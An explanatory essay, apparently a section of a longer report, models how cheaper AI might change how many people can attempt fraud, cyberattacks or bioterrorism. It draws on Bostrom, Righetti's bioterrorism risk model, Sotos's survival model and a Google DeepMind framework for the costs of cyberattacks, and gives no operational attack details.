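# How AI lowers the cost of causing harm, and which actors become capable first

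## The claim and the terms it uses

Large-scale fraud, sabotage and mass violence take money, skill, time and usually helpers, so they have mostly been beyond the reach of ordinary people, including the few who would like to attempt them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work that used to require training or colleagues, which raises the worry that more people will be able to attempt such harm. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, a policy paper on nonstate actors, gives a typical version of this argument. It says that a few years earlier only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could use AI for drones, cyberattacks or online information operations, and that cheap commercial AI has since lowered that barrier. In this debate, a *harmful goal* is an outcome that injures others and that somebody wants to bring about, and a *threat actor* is any person, group or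 state that might pursue one.

The worry combines three claims: costs fall, more actors become able to cause harm, and more harm follows. Each can be true while another is false. If the price of a private jet halved, hardly anyone new could buy one, so a cost can fall a long way without making many more actors capable. More actors can also become capable without any harm following. Almost everyone can now afford to phone strangers abroad in the middle of the night, but very few people do. And harm can rise while the set of capable actors stays the same, for example if lower costs let an established criminal group make twice as many attempts.

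An experiment in which beginners do better at a task with AI help supports the claim that AI lowers the cost of causing harm. To conclude that more actors become capable, we also need to know whether the beginners could finish a whole project or only one stage of it. Any conclusion about an increase in harm requires evidence about people who do not sign up for experiments.

### Cost, uplift and expected harm

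*Cost* here covers the money, skill, labour, time and coordination an actor needs to reach a goal, as well as the risk of getting caught. A surprise party, for example, needs money for food, someone who can cook it, several people to give up their evenings, and forty guests to arrive together, and the guest of honour may find out at any stage. A cheaper caterer would reduce only some of these costs.

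The *feasibility threshold* is the point at which a goal's cost falls within what a given actor can spend. A family with £2,000 for a holiday still can't go if the price of the trip they want drops from £6,000 to £4,000, but they can if it drops from £2,100 to £1,900. The size of a saving is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and a *cost curve*, which plots the cost of one fixed goal over time, has to be compared with the budgets of particular people.

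*Uplift* is the gain in what a person can do with AI compared with a stated *baseline*, meaning what that person could have done without the AI system under assessment. Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. A tourist who uses a chatbot to read a Portuguese menu gains a lot compared with guessing, less compared with using a pocket dictionary, and almost nothing compared with asking a waiter who speaks English. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, compared attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. Comparing a new model with internet access, or with last year's free chatbot, is a stricter test. Baselines also change over time, so each model in a series can add little to the one before even if together they add a great deal to what people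 could do before any of them existed.

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice or from each other, and that written instructions convey badly. A beginner following a bread recipe may have to knead until the dough is elastic without knowing what elastic dough feels like. If this missing skill is the *bottleneck*, the stage that most limits the chance of success or dominates the cost, more recipes will not produce a better loaf. Much of the disagreement about AI and dangerous projects is over how much of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, and whether a model that can answer repeated questions can teach what a manual cannot.

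*Expected harm* puts the pieces together:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage of a success

If a dog tries to take food from the kitchen counter 200 times a year, succeeds one time in twenty, and eats £3 worth each time it succeeds, the expected loss is £30 a year. A second dog doubles the attempts but adds nothing to the loss if it is too short to reach the counter. The harm added by new threat actors likewise depends on more than the number of attempts they make. People who become capable only because a tool got cheaper may succeed less often, or do less damage, than the experts who were already capable.

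Murray and colleagues use this formula but split attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each makes per year. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and had experts, some human and some simulated by language models, estimate how AI changes each factor. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated annual damage above the baseline. No single factor drove the increase across the nine models, and neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more. These estimates are structured guesses, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The results still illustrate why estimating harm requires more than counting capable actors.

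### Capability, intent and opportunity

An actor has the *capability* to cause harm if they can reach a harmful goal, *intent* if they want to, and *opportunity* if circumstances allow it. For example, a good organist who wants to play at midnight has capability and intent, but no opportunity if the church is locked.

Cheaper AI most directly affects capability. It may do little for opportunity where a project depends on physical access or guarded materials. Its effect on intent is harder to judge, because most people never ask themselves whether they want to do something they could not possibly do, and some may start to want it once it becomes easy. Capability, opportunity and intent are also difficult to tell apart from outside. For instance, few terrorist groups have used the most destructive means, but this alone does not show whether they lacked the skill, the wish or the chance.

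### Tiers of attacker

"More actors" is vague unless one specifies which actors, so analysts sort them into *actor tiers*, classes with similar resources and skill. One scale that later studies have borrowed comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which developed it for the narrow purpose of working out how well an AI company must guard its model weights (the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities) against thieves of different strength. The scale has five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

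| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
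| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Strictly speaking, the classes describe operations rather than actors. An untargeted attack by a capable gang is an OC2 operation, even if the gang could do more. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum, with each class including the capacities of those below it.

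The budget levels are unevenly spaced, so the same fall in costs can move one operation down a level and leave another where it was. Suppose money were the only constraint and AI made an operation ten times cheaper. An operation that used to take the full OC4 budget of $10 million would now fit within OC3, but one that used to take the full OC5 budget of $1 billion would still cost $100 million, ten times what OC4 allows. Money is not the only constraint, however. States at the top of the scale also have legal cover, reusable tools, and infrastructure that took decades to build, so another attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

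OC3 groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees, who have much less money and expertise but already have inside access. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. They are quite different when the question is who gains from AI, since an insider starts with opportunity and may lack only skill.

Others have since extended the scale beyond model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the five definitions and applied them to theft of the know-how behind AI progress. Their experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, mainly because those routes exploit the defender's human and procedural failures. How hard an attack is therefore depends partly on the victim. Murray and colleagues used the classes for attacks carried out with AI, such as ransomware from an OC3 group. The scale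 still measures hacking ability and doesn't cover laboratory skill, so an analyst who wants to rank biological threats with it has to supply new definitions.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, he wrote, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, and "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them. Joy called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He thought self-replication would amplify it, because a bomb goes off only once but something that copies itself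 can keep doing damage.

In terms of cost, Joy predicted that knowledge would spread freely and every other component would shrink. Tacit knowledge is the weak point in that prediction. He was more perceptive about the gap between intent and capability. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote, referring to Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs over 17 years.

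The British astronomer Martin Rees reached a similar view soon afterwards in his book *Our Final Century*. In a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014), he explained that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. He gave his reason in an interview on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He said that new technologies let small groups or individuals have global effects, and that some of these people will be foolish.

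Rees also made a $400 bet with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, which the two describe in their essay *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees bet that, before 2021, an episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would begin that caused a million casualties within six months. Pinker objected that few people are eager for senseless destruction, that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to cause it, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishap, defection and surveillance. Rees replied that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. In the terms of the formula, Pinker was arguing about attempts and their chance of success, and Rees about damage. Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, and the two put off settling the bet because they could not rule out a laboratory leak. Ridley (2024) reported that they would settle at the end of 2024,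 and expected Rees to pay. If Rees had won because of a laboratory leak, the cause would have been "bioerror", so the result would not have been evidence about people who intend harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gave the idea its most developed form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes" imagines that in the 1930s physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common household objects. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and the objects would be too common to confiscate, so many cities would eventually be destroyed.

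The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, that no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and that human motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

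Much of the argument relies on the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. Whether so few could destroy civilisation depends on what each could do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced something that killed billions.

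Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual would help little. Nobody knows whether a future invention would require one such person or many thousands to cause a catastrophe, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual moves it by less than a third of one order of magnitude, and he suggests that the risk would fall by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He therefore looks to surveillance, far beyond anything that exists, to stop people before they act. Many readers objected to this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that black balls exist but rejects the surveillance.

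The more telling objection concerns the evidence that causing harm is getting easier. In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson discussed the common warning that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer. A black ball could arrive with little notice, perhaps hours or days between the publication of a result and its misuse, so a reassuring record would not rule one out, and a society that waited for a trend to appear would act too late.

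That answer protects the hypothesis but makes it very hard to check against the past. The claim about AI is easier to check, because it concerns costs that should already be falling, in some cases for goals that people already pursue, and at least some of those costs can be measured. It is therefore fair to ask for Hanson's data series in support of the claim.

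## How a falling cost changes the number of capable actors

When the cost of an attack falls, the number of new attackers depends on how many actors have budgets between the old cost and the new one, and on how many of those actors want to achieve the attack's goal. Simple models can account for both factors and make it easier to see which inputs most affect the result, including some that nobody has measured.

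### When an actor makes an attempt

Suppose that an actor attempts a goal only if they can afford it and think it worth the trouble. In symbols, they go ahead if

c ≤ b and p·v > c + q·k

Here c is the cost of the attempt, excluding the risk of capture, and b is the actor's budget. The chance of success is p, and v is how much success would be worth to the actor. The chance of capture is q, and k is how bad capture would be for them.

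Suppose a teenager is thinking of climbing the fence at a music festival. The train costs £10, getting in would be worth £100 to them, and they have a 50% chance of succeeding. They also have a 20% chance of being caught and fined £150. The expected gain is £50 and the expected cost, including the train, is £40, so they go. If they had only £8, they couldn't afford the train and would stay at home, however much they wanted to get in. If they had plenty of money but the fine were £250, they would stay at home because the expected cost would be £60.

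A new technology can affect either condition. A cheaper train brings in teenagers who couldn't afford the fare, while a lower fence brings in some who could afford it but thought the plan hopeless. The second group wanted to see the band all along, though an observer might think their motives had changed. The rule also leaves out alternatives, since someone who finds the fence worth climbing may still prefer to borrow a friend's wristband.

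### How many more can pay

Budgets are very unequal, with a few large ones and many small ones. A common way to describe such a spread is a power law, in which the number of actors able to pay a cost c is

N(c) = A·c^(−a)

The constant A sets the overall scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly the number of actors who can pay decreases as the cost rises. If the cost falls by a factor of f, that number grows by a factor of f^a. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real population of attackers.

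| Fall in cost | Growth in able actors, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

A tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of capable actors by 10 if the exponent a is 1 and by about 32 if a is 1.5. Two analysts who agree about the cost curve can therefore differ threefold in their estimates of that number.

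Under a power law, most of the newcomers can only just afford the goal. If a is 1 and 1,000 actors can pay £1 million, then 10,000 can pay once the cost drops to £100,000. But half of those 10,000 have less than £200,000 and could not fund a second try. Counting the newcomers as equal to the original 1,000 would overstate how many attempts they can make.

Time is part of the cost too, and there is some evidence about how long people will persist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated how long a lone would-be bioterrorist would keep working before giving up. The estimate draws on past plots, most of which involved guns or explosives, and on a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters. Righetti supposes that, of those who put in one month, 32 per cent would last three months, 16 per cent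 six months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. The number halves each time the period doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Shortening a project from a year to three months would therefore quadruple the number of people willing to work on it to the end. The survey respondents expected people to give up faster, with about 35 per cent remaining at three months and 5 per cent at a year. On their figures, the same change would multiply the number by seven.

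No power law can hold indefinitely as the requirements for an attempt fall, because eventually everyone can meet them. In Righetti's scenario, the financial requirement may already be close to that point. Righetti estimates that about 60 per cent of Americans with science degrees, and 30 per cent of other Americans, have enough disposable wealth for an attempt. Even free equipment would raise the number of science graduates who could pay by only two-thirds. Lowering the skill required could add far more people, because Righetti also estimates that only about 1 per cent of science graduates could do the laboratory work.

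### Whether the newcomers want the goal

Suppose that one in a hundred of the thousand capable actors in the earlier example wants the harmful goal, which makes ten. A tenfold fall in cost makes another 9,000 actors capable. If one in a million of the newcomers wants the goal, they will almost certainly add nobody to those ten. If one in ten wants it, they add 900, and about 90 times as many actors as before are both able and willing to cause the harm.

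Bostrom describes the danger in his "easy nukes" case as an overlap between the people who would destroy civilisation and the people who could. He writes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of able actors would not be very alarming, but many millions would be.

It is not obvious whether people with few resources are more likely to intend harm. People with large budgets usually depend on the cooperation of others and have a lot to lose, which suggests that they are less likely to intend it. Righetti also reports the argument that lone actors are more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies they would want to avoid harming. But specialists are more likely to think of using their speciality as a weapon, and more likely to succeed if they do. Someone who expects a 1 per cent chance of success after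 a year's work has less reason to start than someone who expects a 20 per cent chance after three months.

Righetti thought specialists were more likely than others to attempt an attack, and assumed that in a given year 0.3 per million capable biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. The assumed rate is 0.03 per million for capable science graduates and 0.01 per million for other capable people. The model then compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points, and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1.05 per cent. Risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because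 most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to attempt an attack.

The newcomers still matter despite their lower intent. On Righetti's central figures, biologists with doctorates account for about 70 per cent of expected attempts today but only about 20 per cent in the AI scenario. Their own expected attempts double, but the other groups together make more because they include so many more people.

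The scenario also assumes that the rate of intent doubles among science graduates and everyone else, Righetti reasoning that more people will try something once they know AI has made it more likely to work. Without that doubling, the same central figures would give a four- to fivefold rise instead of a sevenfold one. So a good part of the added risk comes from a link between intent and capability that Righetti based on judgement and suggests modelling properly in future.

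The evidence for the rates of intent is weak. For science graduates, a count of roughly two comparable cases in thirty years suggested a rate of 0.01 per million, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1. Righetti's figure lies between the two, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. Public records may also miss most attempts. For one poison, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar estimates, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. They relied on the same sparse records, so their agreement adds only a little support.

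### From actors to expected harm

Actors usually have more than one way to cause harm, and AI may change each by a different amount. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore calculate expected harm separately for each pathway, subtract what would have happened without AI, and add up the differences:

extra harm = sum over pathways of [(attempts × chance of success × damage) with AI − (attempts × chance of success × damage) without AI]

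Total harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the harm per success, so moderate increases in these factors compound. For example, if thieves make 100 attempts a year to steal from parked bicycles, succeed 10 per cent of the time and take £1,000 worth on each success, the owners lose £10,000 a year. A new tool that doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 15 per cent triples that loss to £30,000. But if the extra attempts all come from thieves who have stopped breaking into sheds, where they took £10,000 worth a year, total harm rises by only £10,000. Counting only the thefts from bicycles would put the increase at £20,000, which is twice the correct figure.

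AI may also affect the stages of a single attack differently, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates a chance of success for each stage. The paper adds that errors are easier to detect in numerical models. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals do not change, something in the model is wrong, whereas a warning of "significantly" more damage is compatible with almost any outcome.

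How useful the equation is depends on the data. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues could start from an existing estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the other inputs themselves, as illustrations. They hold the damage of each successful attack fixed and assume that the chance of success at each stage doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The second assumption matters here because newcomers will probably fail more often. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a defensible number. Righetti does offer numbers, but the 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent a year, which is so wide that it comes close to supporting the same conclusion.

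### Sotos's model of survival

The simplest model of many people who could each cause a catastrophe comes from the search for alien life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. One possible answer is that civilisations do not last. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argued that any species advanced enough for space travel will soon learn to engineer its own biology, and that some individual will then use this knowledge to kill everyone.

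Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this kind of argument into a model with two parameters. E is the number of entities (people or groups) able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that one entity does not end civilisation this year is 1 − P. If the entities act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^E, and the chance of getting through y years is

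(1 − P)^(E·y)

Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E·P) for small P. Half of the remaining civilisations die out in each period of that length. After 80 periods, only one in 2^80, or about one in 10^24, is left, which would explain a quiet galaxy quite well.

Sotos estimated E using PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and one estimate is 179,765 authors. There is no such source for P. The table shows how the median changes with P.

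| Yearly probability per entity (P) | Median survival with E = 179,765 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 years |

Civilisation will probably end within a few decades, or it will last more than 3,000 years, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Sotos concluded that its median lifespan is decades to centuries even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology, but whether those assumptions are optimistic is disputed.

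As a rough check, Righetti's estimates suggest that one in ten million is much too high a value for P at present. They imply that, even among capable biologists with doctorates, only three in ten million would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. For P to be one in ten million, a third of those attempts would have to end civilisation. Righetti gives an attempt only a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, defined as 10,000 deaths or more, and puts the typical toll of such an epidemic at about 2.5 million. Civilisation has survived higher death tolls than that. P could still be higher for future technology, since Righetti was modelling known viruses and Sotos was not.

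Cooper's mean survival of 8,000 years differs from Sotos's 39 partly because Sotos's figure is a median. When the yearly risk is constant, the mean is 1/(E·P), about 1.4 times the median, because a few civilisations last a very long time. Sotos's median therefore corresponds to a mean of 56 years. The rest of the gap comes from the inputs. Cooper's mean corresponds to a constant risk of one in 8,000 a year, compared with one in 56 for Sotos. With Sotos's count of authors, Cooper's result would need a P of about seven in ten billion. The two could therefore agree entirely about the mechanism and still differ by a factor of more than 140. The difference hardly matters for the Fermi paradox, since 8,000 years is very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

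### What the assumptions leave out

Publishing a paper is a poor proxy for the ability to end civilisation. As far as anyone knows, none of the 179,765 authors could do it today. Many biomedical papers list as authors people who supplied the statistics or ran the department, while capable people in companies or secret state programmes may publish nothing. If the project would take a team, counting individuals also overstates the number of capable actors, because most people do not know four colleagues who would be willing to help.

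The model also holds E, the number of capable actors, constant, although the worry about falling costs is that E will grow. Suppose that E starts at Sotos's figure and doubles every ten years, and that newcomers are as dangerous as everyone else. The median then falls from 3,900 years to about 81 if P is one in a billion, and from 39 years to about 19 if P is one in ten million. The hundredfold uncertainty about P now changes the median by a factor of about four instead of a hundred. This is the best argument for taking the number of capable actors seriously even when nobody knows their intentions. It holds only if the doubling continues for decades and newcomers share the intent of the people who were already capable, which they do not in Righetti's model.

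The assumption that attacks are independent is also doubtful. Righetti notes that terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and people with no connection to any group carried out about half of them. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would make another more likely by giving people the idea. Imitation increases the number of ordinary attacks and concentrates them in certain years. In Sotos's model, a fully successful attack ends civilisation, so imitation matters only if smaller attacks or failed attempts inspire someone more capable.

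Sotos's formula also leaves out the response that smaller attacks would provoke. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017), a bioethics article, bases its main criticism of the usual argument on this response. That argument starts from premises such as that a new technology makes dangerous pathogens easier and cheaper to produce and easier to hide, and concludes that terrorists will probably use them. The article defines a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, so an attack that killed a million people would fall far short. But it argues that governments would react to such an attack so forcefully that the premises would soon stop being true. A catastrophe would therefore have to come before any serious but lesser attack, and the article considers this possible but not very likely.

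This is a good objection to a constant P for most kinds of harm, where small incidents are more common than large ones and defenders learn from them. It is weaker for a technology whose first successful use could be catastrophic. It also assumes that governments could make dangerous technology hard to get again, which they could not do in Bostrom's example of bombs made from household objects. How well defenders can keep up also depends partly on how much AI helps them.

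### The one person with P near 1

Sotos's model gives every entity the same P. People obviously differ, and an average can hide the difference that matters most.

An average P of one in ten million among 179,765 people could mean that each of them carries exactly that risk every year. It could also mean that there is a 1.8 per cent chance that the group includes one person who certainly would do it, and that nobody else ever would. The risk in the first year is about 1.8 per cent in both cases, but the chance of surviving a century is about 17 per cent if everyone carries the same small risk. It is about 98 per cent if the risk comes from one possible member and nobody joins or leaves the group, because a group that gets through the first year does not contain that person.

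Groups do change. If an entirely new group of 179,765 people became capable every year, each group would have a 1.8 per cent chance of including someone like that, and the chance of surviving the century would fall back to about 17 per cent. A long quiet period is therefore good evidence about the people who were capable during it, but much poorer evidence about those who become capable later as technology gets cheaper.

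Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) shows how an average can mislead, using an example in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would be no paradox, because it would just mean the coin had landed tails. The same caution applies to Righetti's AI scenario, whose expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year looks modest beside the 842,000 that the bioethics article attributes to unsafe drinking water. Unsafe water kills people every year, whereas in Righetti's scenario about 99 years in 100 would pass without an epidemic from a lone attacker, and the remaining one might bring millions of deaths.

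Whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in one person also affects which measures would help. If it is spread evenly, making everyone half as likely to attack halves the risk. If it comes entirely from one person who is certain to attack within a year, the same measure leaves that person with an even chance of attacking each year, which delays the attack by about a year on average. Finding that person would remove the risk, but a survey of biologists' attitudes would be unlikely to help, because 179,764 of the 179,765 biologists would give reassuring answers.

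## What a harmful project costs and which parts AI makes cheaper

A newsletter and a fruit stall might each cost £20,000 a year to run. A program that writes well could make the newsletter much cheaper but would hardly affect the stall's costs, because the newsletter spends most of its budget on writers and the stall spends most of its budget on fruit. Similarly, how much AI helps a harmful project depends on how much skill, labour, time, coordination, secrecy, materials and money the project needs.

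### What AI can replace

AI can substitute for a good deal of skill, at least in work done on a computer. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, models had begun to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience.

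The substitution is less complete when a person has to act on the answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testing of the model's help with chemical and biological threats. The testers found that it could save time for technically trained users, but that people with less training gained very little and were sometimes worse off. They attributed this to answers that lacked detail and added little to public sources. A trained user can fill in missing details. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge.

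AI can replace labour more fully than a project's other inputs, provided the work consists of text, code or images. Adding another copy of a model costs only the extra computing, not another salary. Projects that need many people for physical tasks, such as carrying boxes or waiting outside a building, save much less because a language model cannot do those tasks.

AI speeds up work but does not shorten waits, so it can draft a letter in seconds but cannot make the post arrive sooner. Google assessed how much Gemini 3 Pro helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and found that most of the benefit was time saved. It judged that this would not add to expected harm on a severe scale. Larger time savings could matter more, since Righetti's figures imply that more people would finish a project if it were shorter.

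AI reduces the need for coordination mainly by reducing the number of people a project needs, since an organiser has to find, persuade and trust each helper. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of online influence campaigns, describes a move from coordinated human operators to groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal. AI does little to reduce coordination in projects that still need several people in the same place at the same time.

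AI could make a harmful project easier or harder to keep secret. A project with fewer helpers has fewer people who might reveal it. AI can also remove clues. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones had long helped defenders spot influence operations, and *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that AI helps operators avoid these mistakes. However, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas express themselves very consistently, which may make them easier to detect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor what its users ask for.

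AI barely changes the cost of materials, because it can describe them but can't supply them. This matters a great deal for physical weapons but hardly at all for fraud or propaganda.

Money overlaps with everything else on the list, because people spend it on wages, materials and equipment. AI saves money only where it replaces something the actor was paying for, and it adds computing costs, so an actor who spends most of their budget on rent will save little.

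### How a change at one stage affects the whole

Suppose a project has four stages, all of which must succeed, and that their chances of success are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045

The table shows how this changes if AI helps with different stages.

| Help from AI | Chance that the project succeeds |
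|---|---|
| None | 0.045 |
| Stage 1 rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Stage 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Stage 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.135 |
| Stages 2, 3 and 4 each rise by half | 0.152 |

Raising stage 2 from 0.5 to 0.9 and raising stage 3 from 0.2 to 0.6 both add 40 percentage points. The help with stage 3 increases the project's chance of success more, because it triples the chance of completing that stage, while the help with stage 2 nearly doubles the chance of completing stage 2. Modest help at several stages can also do as much as a lot of help at one. In the last row, the three stages rise only to 0.75, 0.3 and 0.75, but the project becomes more than three times as likely to succeed.

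Saving time can also raise the chance of success if the actor can repeat a failed stage. Someone with time for one try at stage 3 has a 0.2 chance of passing it. With time for three independent tries, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, and the whole project's chance of success rises from 0.045 to about 0.11. Extra tries help much less if the actor keeps failing for the same reason, such as not understanding the task.

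A project's total cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. If AI makes 60 per cent of that total ten times cheaper, that share shrinks to 6 per cent of the original total and the other 40 per cent stays the same, so the project still costs 46 per cent of what it used to. The unchanged part now makes up 87 per cent of the remaining cost, so further progress in the same kind of AI can save little more. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a whole program can run when only part of it speeds up.

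For an actor who can keep trying without getting caught, the cost that matters is the average cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs £1,000 and succeeds 4.5 per cent of the time, each success costs about £22,000. If the cost of an attempt falls to £460 and the chance of success rises to 13.5 per cent, each success costs about £3,400. Together, the two changes reduce the cost per success more than sixfold, a much larger reduction than either would produce alone.

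Success is more likely when any one of several routes is enough than when every step has to work. Suppose that during a strike each train and bus has a 20 per cent chance of running, independently of the others. A traveller who needs three connecting trains has less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving, while one who can take any of three buses has a 49 per cent chance.

When an actor can choose between several routes to the same harm, their cost is that of the cheapest route that works. If the routes cost £500, £800 and £2,000, making the £2,000 route three times cheaper leaves the minimum at £500, but making it ten times cheaper lowers the minimum to £200. So AI can improve for years at one method of causing harm without affecting anyone's decision, and then start to affect decisions quite quickly. Defenders gain more from blocking a stage that every route shares than from blocking a single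 route.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the fullest account of AI risk as a matter of falling cost. The researchers make what they call the cost collapse argument. Advanced cyberattacks have required so much time, expertise and infrastructure that only well-resourced actors could manage them. An expert can take months, for example, to find a software flaw that nobody else knows about. If AI automates the stages that demand the most of these resources, the barrier could largely disappear.

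To track this, they proposed a "basket of cyber goods" that would follow the costs of typical attacks, much as a consumer price index follows the prices of things that households typically buy. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as records of past incidents, and settled on seven types of attack: phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

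The analogy with inflation is imperfect. Statisticians put goods in the basket because households buy them. Rodriguez and colleagues chose common and severe attacks, but they also favoured those that AI seemed likely to help with. Their basket may therefore overstate how much AI reduces the cost of cyberattacks in general, just as a price index would understate inflation if statisticians picked goods whose prices looked likely to fall.

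The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises AI companies to do. Ten of Google's security experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that each stage of 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards would require if a Google cyber expert of median skill repeated it without AI. The researchers priced the work using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

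Preparing the software and other tools took the largest share of the cost, 36 per cent on average, and researching the target took 19 per cent. Even if both became ten times cheaper, the average attack would still cost about half what it did before, which is too much for someone who could afford only a tenth of the original cost.

The framework's remaining steps are to test AI on tasks from the bottleneck stages and to combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for a model that could save attackers more. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. It solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, not new abilities.

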